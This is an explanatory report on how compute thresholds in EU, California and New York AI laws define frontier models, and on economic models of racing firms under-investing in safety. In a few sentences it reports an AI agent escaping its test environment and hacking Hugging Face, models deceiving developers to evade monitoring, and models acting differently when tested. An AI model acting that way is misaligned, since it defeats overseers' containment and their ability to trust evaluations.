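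The law has some force because large frontier developers must follow the frameworks they publish. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and they may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers. To spare start-ups, an Assembly committee proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million for large developers, which legislators later raised to $500 million, including affiliates' revenue. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents, but the section on fines mentions only large ones.

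New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher bill. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite much of it, and the 2026 amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. It now uses that law's definition of catastrophic risk, which has a lower casualty threshold than the original bill's 100. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

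| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Company's revenue | No test | Over $500 million for the full duties | Over $500 million |
| Reporting incidents | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the code) | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
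| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU and California differ more in their fines than in their thresholds. A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could owe up to €600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million per violation in California.

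Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two states' laws. Congress has passed nothing similar, although *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills.

### What the compute lines catch

Engineers estimate the training compute of a language model with a simple formula:

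training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many now do, only those parameters count.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold and about a third of California's. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, is almost exactly this size. The EU would presume that it has systemic risk, but California and New York would not count it as a frontier model.

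Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that each year developers need only about one-sixth as much computing to get the same ability. If that pace holds, a developer could match the model in the example a year later with 6 × 10^24 operations, which is under both thresholds. The new model could do everything the old one could, including anything dangerous, but its developer would have no duty to notify the Commission.

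A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, warns that cheaper computing and rising investment could push more developers over the threshold. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group, had counted about 30 models above 10^25 operations. A threshold can cover ordinary models and miss better ones at the same time, because less efficient developers may exceed it while more efficient ones stay below it.

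How much the missed models matter depends on the kind of danger. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen stays dangerous even after better models appear, so a fall in the compute needed to train one is a serious problem. In cybersecurity, an older model may matter less, because defenders can use newer ones to fix the flaws it would find. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities fits cybersecurity better than pathogens, because it compares each model with the most advanced models of its time.

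### How the laws count earlier training

A threshold is easy to avoid if a developer can split one large training run into several small ones. SB 53 prevents this by counting the computation used in the original run together with that used in any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good results) or other material changes. This rule has become more important as developers do more of their work after the initial training, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a growing source of improvement. If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a first version and another 4 × 10^25 to turn it into a second, the second version's total is 1.1 × 10^26, so it counts as a frontier model.

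The result is different when another company does the extra training. Suppose a start-up takes a model that its maker trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^24 of its own. The total is above the threshold, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power themselves. The start-up has not, so under the most natural reading it has no duties.

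SB 1047 would have covered a company that fine-tuned someone else's model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million doing so. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25. These rules exempt the thousands of firms that make small adjustments, but someone can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that compute.

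Distillation creates a larger gap, because a developer can use a huge model to write examples and then train a much smaller model on them. The EU counts the operations used to generate such data. SB 53's definition does not mention them, so the small model may fall below 10^26 operations even though much of its skill comes from a model above that threshold. The original RAISE bill covered models distilled from a frontier model if they cost more than $5 million to train.

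### Anthropic's disclosure

These gaps looked fairly theoretical until December 2026, because outsiders assumed that the best models were far above the line. Then Anthropic's chief science officer revealed, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. Many of these models were well below the line, and some had advanced the frontier.

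*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. Anthropic therefore counts in much the same way as SB 53. But "most" allows exceptions, and a commenter on the post guessed that the company's largest models had used more.

Those exceptions matter legally because a developer's framework and the reports it must publish at release have to cover only its frontier models. A company needs only one model trained with more than 10^26 operations to be a frontier developer, so Anthropic may still have to publish a framework and protect whistleblowers. But a developer could release a market-leading model below that threshold with no legal duty to explain how it had assessed the risk of catastrophe.

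This undermines the main purpose of SB 53. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how California is carrying out the law, describes it as a way to gather evidence on AI risks so that legislators can write better rules later. If the models of greatest interest fall below the threshold, developers will supply that evidence only when they choose to.

In 2026, an OpenAI agent got out of its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. SB 53 did not cover the hack, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

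Moving the threshold might not have been enough. SB 53 treats loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour and requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that steals data without injuring anyone could fall outside the reporting duty even if its training took 10^27 operations.

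Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the computing threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal more credible than a company's usual advice on regulation. But if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, the computing needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about 15 months, so the lower threshold would soon have the same problem.

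### Tests of capability

The most direct alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. A legislator could require strict safeguards for any model that substantially helps a novice make a biological weapon, even if it took little computing to train, and exempt large but harmless models. Companies' own safety frameworks already use tiers based on capability.

A model's danger is hard to measure. To find out how much a model helps novices, researchers have to recruit some, give half of them the model and compare what the two groups achieve in a laboratory. Such a trial can take months, and its result may be out of date once someone finds a better way to prompt the model. Written tests are cheaper but measure the danger less directly. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, so a ten-point gain on a test may be a large advance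 at one level and a trivial one at another. A legislator who wrote a score into law would have trouble knowing how much danger it represented.

Tests are also easier to game than a count of operations. A developer can stop testing once it has a low score, or train the model to do badly on the test questions. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common. And developers can't run most of these tests until they have a model, when staff may already be using it.

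Some researchers have looked for a measure between compute and capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. More efficient training lowers this loss, as does more computing. But the measure doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's article, gives an example from OpenAI's models. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and o3 a loss of 0.902, yet o3 scored 149 on a combined index of capabilities and GPT-4.5 only 137. A limit between the two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for low loss.

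### Users and companies

Counting a model's users takes far less work than testing the model. The EU already counts users of online platforms, which face extra rules once they have 45 million monthly users there. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission weighs this with the other criteria when it designates models.

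Classifying models by their number of users suits harms that grow with a model's audience, such as manipulation or a failure that stops thousands of firms from working. It is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because a single user could make a weapon with a model's help, and a model could escape before release, when it has no customers. Companies also dispute the counts. The fashion retailer Zalando challenged its classification as a very large platform in court, partly over how the Commission had counted its users, and lost in September 2025.

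A rule that applies to companies rather than individual models would solve the problem that Anthropic revealed. Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative test would cover any developer that spends at least $1 billion a year on research, however little computing it uses for each model. Accountants can check spending, and a firm cannot reduce it much without falling behind its competitors. Its owners could divide the work among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but legislators can prevent this by counting affiliates' spending together, as SB 53 does for revenue.

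A revenue test can miss well-funded developers that have nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. It could have trained a model far above 10^26 operations and still escaped the full duties of SB 53 because it had little or no revenue. A spending test would probably have covered it. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. The foundation worries that developers will face a different definition in every state.

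Tests based on company size miss small firms with dangerous models, and they also cover large firms' harmless models unless the law adds a way to distinguish between models.

### Compute as a first filter

The best defence of compute thresholds is that they were meant to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to measure danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends them as an initial filter, after which regulators would use other evidence to decide which safeguards a model needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also favours combining compute with other measures.

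A filter has to be easy to apply and has to work early. A developer plans its training compute before it starts, so it can know its legal position months before there is a model to test. Officials can check the compute it reports against chip purchases and cloud bills. Filters based on a model's abilities or users don't offer these advantages.

A filter can also catch more models than necessary without much harm if the next step requires little of developers. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training a model with 10^25 operations then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs $14 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A developer with that budget can pay for a basic set of safety tests. At 10^26 operations, training costs about $140 million. A threshold set there would exempt more companies, but it would now miss some of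 the best models.

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too fast for a fixed compute threshold to work. Anthropic's disclosure supports her argument against a fixed threshold. It is weaker evidence against using compute at all, because a lower threshold combined with a test of company spending would still have covered the developer, and probably most of its models.

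Such a filter would need regular adjustment. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out a yearly review of SB 53's definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the definitions are and whether outsiders can verify them. These criteria favour compute and spending over capability tests. But the department can only advise, and legislators must pass a new law to change the definitions. Under the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a state agency would have updated the definition every year by regulation.

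The governor's advisers have since recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, press release, November 2026). Until legislators act on this recommendation, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside California's frontier tier even if it is the most capable in the world, whereas the Commission could still designate a model trained with 9 × 10^24.

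## Do competing firms under-invest in preventing catastrophe?

A firm under-invests in safety when it passes up a precaution that would prevent more expected harm than it costs. Economists have two reasons to expect this of frontier developers. First, a developer would bear only part of the damage from a disaster, and this would be true even if it had no competitors. Second, a developer that takes time to be careful may lose the lead to a competitor.

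### Harm to people who never bought the product

Companies in most industries have good reasons to sell safe products. Customers pay less for goods they know to be dangerous, accidents damage a firm's reputation, and victims sue. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) starts from the standard economic result that firms would spend as much on safety as society would want if markets worked well and everyone had perfect information about a product's dangers.

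This result no longer holds when a product harms people who did not buy it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. The fault endangered both drivers and pedestrians, who had no say in which car the driver bought. Economists call the harm to pedestrians an externality. A company that does not bear the cost of such harm has too little reason to prevent it.

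Suppose a precaution costs a developer $200 million and lowers the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a thousand. The precaution prevents $1 billion of expected harm, five times its cost. But if the developer is worth $100 billion, its owners can lose no more than that. To them the precaution is worth only $100 million, half of what it costs, so they would turn it down. The threat of lawsuits would change little, because the company cannot pay out more than it has.

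Information about the dangers of AI is also poor. Customers cannot inspect a large model for them, and Askell and colleagues point out that its developer may not understand it well either. Customers also cannot wait for accidents to reveal a danger if the first accident could be a catastrophe. Future generations would bear some of the damage too, and they cannot sue anyone or take their business elsewhere.

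### Caution can cost a firm the lead

The first company to develop a technology may win customers who find it hard to switch later, and may secure scarce chips, data and staff before its competitors do. If one company speeds up by spending less on safety, the others can expect to fall behind, which gives them a reason to cut their own safety spending. Askell and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

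Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this idea into a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some ability, *c*, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score builds the AI:

score = *c* − *s*

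The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s* to it, so it gains *εes*/*μ*. The cost is that it would have won anyway 1/*n* of the time, and those wins are now more dangerous, so it loses *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice, the gain equals the cost:

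*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, more teams or more enmity leads to less safety. A higher *μ* leads to more safety, because when teams differ greatly in skill, skimping on safety seldom changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1:

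| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

More teams and more information do not always make a race more dangerous. When teams know only their own ability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger. With the importance of skill (*μ*) at 5 and enmity (*e*) at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to just over 1% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. Knowing everyone's ability can also be safer than knowing only one's own, if skill matters little and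 enmity is low. *Information in Risky Technology Races*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on later models and concludes that public knowledge of capabilities seems to help while the technology is at an early, uncertain stage. It also warns against putting much trust in any one model.

The results depend heavily on enmity (*e*). Five teams that know neither their own ability nor their rivals' face a 60% chance of disaster at *e* = 1 but only 20% at *e* = 0.5. A company that came second in AI could still have a good business, which suggests that *e* is well below 1.

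### Two labs and a prize

A smaller example shows when caution fails. Two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and neither gets anything if there is a disaster. If both are careful, each wins half the time and the chance of disaster is 5%, so each can expect 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5. A lab that cuts safety while its rival stays careful wins 80% of the time. The table shows what happens if cutting safety is fairly dangerous and if it is very dangerous.

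| | Fairly dangerous: chance of disaster | Expected winnings | Very dangerous: chance of disaster | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5% | 47.5 each | 5% | 47.5 each |
| One cuts safety | 20% | 64 for that lab, 16 for its rival | 45% | 44 for that lab, 11 for its rival |
| Both cut safety | 35% | 32.5 each | 60% | 20 each |

When cutting safety is fairly dangerous, the two labs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each earns more by cutting safety whatever the other does. A lab that cuts safety earns 64 instead of 47.5 if its rival is careful, and 32.5 instead of 16 if its rival also cuts. Both labs therefore cut safety, and each ends up 15 worse off than if both had been careful.

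The labs cut safety even though they would lose the whole prize in a disaster. They would choose caution only if a disaster also hurt them in some other way, for example if they had to pay damages or the people in charge feared for their own lives. Cutting safety adds 16.5 to a lab's expected winnings and 15 percentage points to the chance of disaster, whatever its rival does. The additional harm to the lab from a disaster would therefore have to exceed 16.5/0.15 = 110, slightly more than the prize itself.

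When cutting safety is very dangerous, a lab with a careful rival earns 47.5 by being careful and 44 by cutting safety, so two careful labs have no reason to change. But if both are cutting safety, neither gains by stopping alone, because it would earn 11 instead of 20. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. With these numbers, a lab should be careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 72% likely to be careful too.

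*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, finds a similar switch in a game where two sides can either build superintelligence or pause. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of it is enough to make a mutual pause stable. The post argues that a treaty would then need verification more than punishment, because neither side would want to break the treaty if it trusted the other to pause.

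The 10% figure applies to decision-makers who consider not only profit but also the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, or at least to themselves. A company that cared only about profit would never pause, however high the risk, because pausing earns nothing in this game and the company would therefore have nothing to lose by building.

### Races in which firms can respond

Real developers can speed up or slow down many times and watch what their rivals do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. When the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and more likely as the gap grows.

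The result depends on four quantities. One is the hazard of racing, *λ*, which is the rate at which disaster would strike if both firms raced. Another is the speed of safety research, *g*, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. The other two are the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, *α*, and the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, *β*. The firms can either race or keep pace with safety research:

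- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), only racing is stable.
- If *λ* is between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

In one of the paper's examples, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both limits, which makes pacing easier because firms give up less by waiting for the research.

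Between the limits, each firm keeps to the safe pace because it knows that breaking away would start a race. This is the stag hunt again, with retaliation added. Above the upper limit, the danger is so great that a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not. But if the firms are already too far ahead of safety research, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for the research to catch up.

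Below the lower limit, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. They would race even if they could sign a binding agreement to slow down, so a failure to cooperate does not explain the race. Society might still want them to slow down, because it would lose much more in a disaster than the two firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh leave these wider losses out, but note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took them into account.

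The two economists' earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), examines a race in which a firm that stops cannot restart. If the danger is high, each firm wants to stop as long as its rival stops too. When firms see each other's decisions immediately, the race ends at a predictable point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and follow. When firms learn of each other's decisions slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

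Part of *Racing to Ruin* models firms that each suspect their rival may be a reckless type that never stops. If trust in the rival is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, but when trust is high, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection doesn't always help, because it also tempts each firm to wait until it sees the other stop.

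These findings seem to contradict the claim by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes races more dangerous. But the teams in their model choose once and cannot react, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm can reward a rival's restraint or respond to a breach. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, one of them can build up a lead before the other reacts, and at moderate levels of danger pacing continues only if that delay is short. AI companies release models several times a year and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions seem closer to their situation.

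### How much does each cause matter?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure the two causes separately. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate AI engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs decides what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. A lab that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

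In Gan's model, racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, at the level that maximises their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, and set the market's reward for a head start at the level that would make them do so. At that level, being a year ahead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The model calculates the 69 months and the 6% from these inputs. Its common rule is also extreme, leaving only 0.06% of computing power for capability research. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would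 still be 47%.

The model expresses the pressure to race as a hurdle, which is how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. For *N* labs the hurdle is:

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), *κ* is the reward for a head start (7.5% a month) and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). For three labs, the hurdle is about 8.3%. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this. The externality adds 0.5, because each lab ignores the harm its research may do to the other two. The contest for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5. Under a common rule, labs would accept the delay if it removed just 0.25%.

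The contest's share of the total danger depends on which of the two causes is removed first. If the prize no longer depends on speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule's result. If each lab instead first has to count all the harm its research may do to the industry, the chance falls to 33%, and then removing the contest accounts for only the last 39% of the improvement. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other.

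| | 75% chance of catastrophe when racing | 25% chance when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Share due to the contest, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Share due to the contest, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

At a 25% risk of catastrophe, the externality accounts for more than half of the gap on average. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, though those do not assume a race at full speed. Below about 12%, labs in the model race even without a contest, because those that are impatient for profits and ignore the harm to others would still put more than half of their computing power into research.

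Gan's externality is narrower than the one Askell and colleagues describe because it covers only losses to other labs. It leaves out deaths and damage among the public, even in the common rule. Including them would make the externality a larger part of the problem, although a full account would also have to include the public's gains from getting better AI sooner. Gan's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much of the danger to society comes from competition.

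The results on partial measures are more useful because they depend less on how one divides the blame. If one lab alone slows to the common rule's pace, the others cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound every lab. If all three labs raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25% but remain free to race, they respond by putting the remaining 75% into research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Gan applies this to the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which calls for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

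The model simplifies a lot by assuming that labs choose a fixed research share, cannot react to a rival's lead, and earn nothing from customers during the race. A lab with paying customers can also use its computing power to serve them, which might make it less eager to race.

### Would fewer firms be safer?

Merging competing firms might reduce the danger if competition causes it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. In its model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and makes a disaster more likely.

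When more than a certain number of firms compete, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains why in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some company leaders warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology. The same leaders might sincerely welcome a rule that bound every firm, because it would relieve the pressure to keep up.

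If each firm gets more resources, AGI arrives sooner regardless of how many firms there are. But according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the extra resources lower the risk of disaster below the same critical number of firms and raise it above that number. In a market with few firms, extra resources can go toward safety as well as speed. Restricting access to computing power could therefore increase the risk in a small industry and reduce it in a crowded one.

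Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In that model, every player pushes a dangerous activity further, and all of them perish if it crosses an unknown threshold. The danger arises when there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. Polborn also co-wrote the AGI model with two other economists, so the disagreement comes from the assumptions. Firms in the AGI model split a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety, while players in the 2025 model share a single unknown threshold.

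Gan's model mostly supports the AGI paper. When two labs race, they put 11% of their computing power into research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. With four labs, those figures rise to 95% and 81%. This assumes that an extra lab adds no danger simply by existing. If each lab does add its own hazard, every lab may race less as more join, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

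The models give some support to the view that a frontier with three firms is safer than one with ten, but not enough to justify a merger on safety grounds alone. A merger leaving one firm would end the contest, but the externality would remain because a monopolist, too, can lose only what it owns in a catastrophe. Customers unhappy with its safety record would also have no rival to switch to.

### Why firms might be careful anyway

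In the race models, a disaster destroys a firm's profits, so the models already include its commercial interest in survival, but not the feelings of the people who run it. Askell and colleagues describe a company that cares only about profit as an implausible worst case. Executives, investors and engineers have families, and many of them joined the industry believing that AI could be dangerous. In the two-lab example, the labs choose caution once the harm they would suffer in a disaster, beyond the loss of the prize, is slightly greater than the prize's value. A chief executive who expected to die in the disaster could easily consider the harm that great.

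The argument that self-interest will lead firms to prevent catastrophe is strong for extinction, which nobody at the company would escape, but weaker for smaller catastrophes. If criminals used a model to shut down hospitals in another country and hundreds of patients died, the developer's staff would be horrified but safe, and its owners might lose a few per cent of their wealth. Laws such as SB 53 cover many events of this size.

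The argument also depends on the people in charge believing that the danger is real. Leaders disagree about this, and the least worried will tend to move fastest. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of danger can last, so having mostly worried leaders offers limited protection if even one is unworried.

Customers also give firms a reason to invest in safety. A bank, for example, will pay more for a chatbot that doesn't make up interest rates. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. The firms bear the losses when the model makes a mistake. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. Both the provider and the firms can pay for extra training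 that makes such accidents rarer.

Competition makes these firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals. The same desire to get ahead that causes the race to the bottom therefore causes a race to the top here. If two firms sell fairly similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 means identical), a firm gains a third more when it alone lowers its costs than when both firms do. Each firm therefore has a reason to reduce accidents, even though their efforts largely cancel out.

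The effect is weaker for the model's provider. Its safety training helps every firm that uses the model, but the provider receives only part of the benefit, through the fees it negotiates with them. It may therefore spend too little, even though the firms together would gain by paying it to do more. Intense competition can also reduce total spending on safety, because firms with thin profits have less to invest.

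Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only lesser errors that become rarer with more training data. The two kinds of safety appeal to different buyers. A travel agency benefits directly from a chatbot that gets cancellation rules right. It gains almost nothing from months of testing whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen, and it may prefer a competing model that is ready now. Competition can therefore improve everyday reliability while reducing efforts to prevent catastrophe. A company's good record on reliability is weak evidence that it is spending enough on catastrophe prevention.

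Reputation has a similar limit. It works well against failures that happen often enough for customers to notice, but a developer that skips a precaution against a 1-in-1,000 disaster will look as safe as its rivals in almost every year and have lower costs.

Drug companies gain a great deal from being first to market, yet they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make these companies pay for much of the harm they cause. The example therefore supports the view that competition and safety can coexist, but it doesn't show that firms would be safe without rules.

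Being first may also be worth less than the race models assume. A company that follows the leader can learn from its research, see what customers want and wait for the law to settle. Askell and colleagues cite studies finding that these advantages often outweigh those of going first, and they present their own argument as a pessimistic scenario in which the lead is at least moderately valuable. If the lead is worth less than that, the race largely disappears, leaving only the externality as a reason for firms to under-invest.

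Someone who thinks catastrophe is extremely unlikely can accept all of these models and still think firms spend enough on preventing it. If the $200 million precaution lowered the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a hundred million, it would prevent $10,000 of expected harm. A firm that bought it would be wasting money it could have spent on curing diseases or preventing ordinary accidents.

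This is the most important objection, and it can't be settled with race models, which take the danger as given. But if firms hold this view and are mistaken, Fudenberg and Koh's model implies that they will race, because they think the hazard is low, and that neither self-interest nor their rivals will slow them down.

### Which assumptions decide the answer?

The externality argument needs the fewest assumptions. It assumes that a catastrophe is likely enough to be worth preventing and that the firm stands to lose much less than everyone else. Even a developer worth $1 trillion would meet the second condition in any disaster that killed millions of people. People mainly dispute the first, and anyone who accepts it should expect firms to spend too little on prevention even without competition.

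Competition worsens under-investment in preventing catastrophe only if a lead over rivals is valuable and caution takes time. Whether both conditions hold depends on the type of safety work. Training a model to make fewer mistakes can help a company win customers, so competition encourages it. But delaying a finished model for three months of testing gives rivals that time to catch up.

The remedy that would work depends on how dangerous the technology is. If the danger is high and the firms know it, they would gain from slowing down together, so an industry agreement with good monitoring could be enough. If the danger is low from the firms' point of view but still unacceptable to society, they would not want such an agreement, and only outside pressure would slow them down.

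None of the models uses data on what AI companies spend on safety or gain from being first. Gan assumed the racing speed and worked out how large the reward for a head start would have to be to explain that speed. To measure that reward, researchers would have to start with what companies do when a rival is about to overtake them.

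## How have AI companies behaved under competition?

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a study of what people do when a rival pulls ahead. They recruited people online, matched them in pairs and asked each to play a company developing a new technology.

In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediate points. Against a safe rival, an unsafe choice earned 2.4 points and a safe one earned 1. Against an unsafe rival, they earned 2 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of stopping after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize.

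The winner, or both players after a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of this was a fixed maximum (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe. A winner in the 60% group who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players acted unsafely about equally often at 60% and 90%, and somewhat more often at 10%.

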